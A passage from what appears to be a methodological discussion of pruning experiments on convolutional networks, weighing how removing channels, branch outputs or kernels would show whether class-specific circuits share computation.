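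The circuits would have to be much smaller than the certified ones, which keep about a third of the channels. Removing a third of the channels could ruin accuracy on every class, making the gap near zero even if the circuits were quite specific. The random controls should have the same number of channels in each stage as the circuits. Researchers should also compare removing channels after the addition with removing only branch outputs, because zeroing a stream channel could also delete features that other classes need. Repeating the experiment with kernels would show whether the classes share computation or only channels. If removing kernels harmed mainly one class while removing whole filters harmed many, the classes would be sharing channels but using different weights.
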